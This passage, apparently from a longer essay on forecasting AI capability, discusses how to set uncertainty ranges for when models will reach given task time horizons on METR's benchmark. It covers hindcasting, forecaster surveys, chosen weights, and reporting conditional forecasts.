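Searching for a good fit makes the problem worse. Chatfield describes neural networks fitted to a well-known set of airline data. Their errors on new data were typically about twice as large as their errors on the data used to fit them. If new AI models scattered twice as widely around the trend as the five in the earlier example, and the forecaster allowed for that throughout the calculation, the range for the 167-hour date would grow from plus or minus 10 months to plus or minus 19 months.

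Using past errors requires forecasts of data that were not used to fit the model. Chatfield describes an early version of hindcasting, which Williams and Goodman (1971) applied to the number of business telephone lines in service. They refitted the model after each added observation. Because the errors were lopsided, Williams and Goodman took the ends of their interval from the distribution of past errors instead of assuming a normal distribution.

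This works well with hundreds of observations, but METR's record is far too short. Suppose that a forecaster has n past errors and the next error comes from the same distribution. Since it is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1,

chance that the next error lies between the smallest and largest so far = (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

A seven-year record allows at most three non-overlapping two-year forecasts. The range of their three errors has only a 50% chance of containing the next error, and a 95% chance would require 39 errors. Using overlapping forecasts would increase the count, but their errors would mostly reflect the same surprises.

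A line through METR's current estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-4 has a doubling time of 222 days. Anyone who had extended it in March 2023 would have expected a horizon of 320 minutes in late February 2027. Opus 4.5 reached that level in November 2025, 15 months sooner, so the forecast was wrong by almost a third of the expected four-year wait. A single case with only two models in the fit can't set the width of an interval, but it suggests that a range of a few months would be too narrow.

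One way around the shortage is to use forecast errors from other fields. Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies produced thousands of them, but using them for AI requires assuming that AI time horizons behave like the costs of solar panels and transistors.

### Asking forecasters

People can take into account information that isn't in the trend data, such as plans for new data centres or doubts about a benchmark. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The longest such horizon at the time was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median predictions.

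| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year an 80% horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year. Measured in doublings, the horizon had also grown by nearly nine-tenths of the amount the median expert had expected by December.

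The forecasts were close to a simple extrapolation. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year requires one doubling every 216 days, near METR's long-run figure of 207 days. Forecasters who had given more weight to the recent pace would have come closer to the result.

The answers for eight hours are harder to explain. At 207 days per doubling, a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours in September 2027, but the median expert said 2030. A small chance of a plateau can't explain that gap, since a 10% chance moved the median by only five weeks in the earlier example. Many of the experts must have expected a marked slowdown or doubted that anybody could measure the result. That doubt would have been reasonable, because a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would usually have a 50% horizon of 32 to 48 hours, well beyond what METR's suite could measure reliably.

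A table of medians also doesn't show how unsure each person was. The gap between 2028 and 2037 reflects disagreement between groups, but the members of a group could all give the same year and each still be very uncertain about it. A survey can replace a trend interval only if it collects each person's full range of dates.

Asking people for a range adds information, but the range may still be too narrow, as ranges from formulas tend to be. Chatfield reports that people are generally overconfident when they give intervals by judgement, and he quotes a review that called the evidence on their accuracy "not very encouraging".

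### The objection that this is only judgement

A sceptic could say that these wider intervals present opinion as statistics, whereas METR's narrower interval comes from data. The equal weights in the three-pace example were not based on evidence, and an assumed 10% chance of a plateau was enough to remove the upper end of the range.

The objection is correct that the numbers come from chosen weights. An 80% range built this way has no tested record of containing the actual date 80% of the time, and a forecaster who publishes one without its weights is asking readers to trust it more than is justified.

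But the narrower interval also depends on judgement, because using a single curve gives every other curve a weight of zero. That is a stronger assumption than equal weights, and much harder for readers to notice. Draper proposes publishing the forecast from each structure along with its probability, so that readers can decide whether the combination is sensible. In the same discussion, the statistician Andrew Grieve went further and asked to see how the results change with the starting weights. In the earlier table, which does this on a small scale, the median can move by more than a year, but most of the probability still falls before the end of 2028 in every row without a plateau.

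Forecasters can also test their weights. Draper suggests hindcasting from various past dates and adjusting the weights until the ranges contain the right share of outcomes. AI time horizons have too short a history for much hindcasting, but explicit judgements can still improve because people can see when and why those judgements change.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters shorten their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. They attribute the change to METR's new task suite, the latest models and a closer look at older data. The forecaster who chose 4 months also lowers his estimate of the 80% horizon an AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one. At his pace, that change by itself brings the date forward by about six months. A reader who accepts the faster pace but not the lower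 requirement can restore the three-year horizon and keep the new doubling time.

By contrast, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the author's probability that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. The author is reluctant to extrapolate the horizon trend for four years, since slower growth in computing power could bend it down and increasingly general abilities could bend it up. A forecaster can allow for both possibilities when estimating the probability of a milestone by a stated date, without having a formula for either.

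### How to report the date

A forecaster can publish both the conditional interval and the wider one if readers can see how they differ. The forecaster should state the condition, the interval if it holds, how likely it is to hold, and the interval without assuming it.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explicitly assumes, in forecasting when AI systems will outperform human programmers, that there will be no large-scale catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the developers themselves, and no major disruption to supply chains. Readers therefore know when to stop relying on the forecast, but they also need to know how likely these assumptions are to fail.

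A good way to forecast an event that may never happen is to ask separately whether it will happen and when, as the Forecasting Research Institute's survey did. It asked for the probability that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and then for the year, assuming they do. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, on that assumption, a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone with exactly those views would put the overall chance by 2050 at 40%, half of the 80%, which a forecast of 2050 alone would not show.

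The table shows METR's 2025 forecast in this form, next to the three-pace example with a plateau. The example's weights are still arbitrary.

| | METR's 2025 forecast | Three-pace example with a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | A 50% time horizon of 167 hours on METR's kind of software task | The same |
| Condition | The pace since 2019 continues | Horizons keep doubling every 131 days |
| 80% range if the condition holds | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 (mid-2030 in the paper's summary) | May 2027 to January 2028 |
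| Probability that the condition holds | Not stated | 30% |
| Forecast without the condition | Not stated | 10% by late December 2026, 50% by late October 2027, 75% by August 2028, 10% never |

The two entries marked "not stated" have to stay that way, because Kwa and colleagues give no probability that the trend will continue and nobody else can supply one for them. In effect, they forecast in their introduction that if the pace since 2019 continues, a model will first reach a 167-hour horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031 (80% interval). They also give no probability for a separate condition, that such a model could do a month of real software work.

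This format also makes the forecast easier to judge afterwards. If a model reaches 167 hours in 2027 because progress sped up, METR's conditional range will not have been wrong, since its condition did not hold. Readers could fault a forecaster who had given that condition a 90% chance, but not one who had given it 40%.
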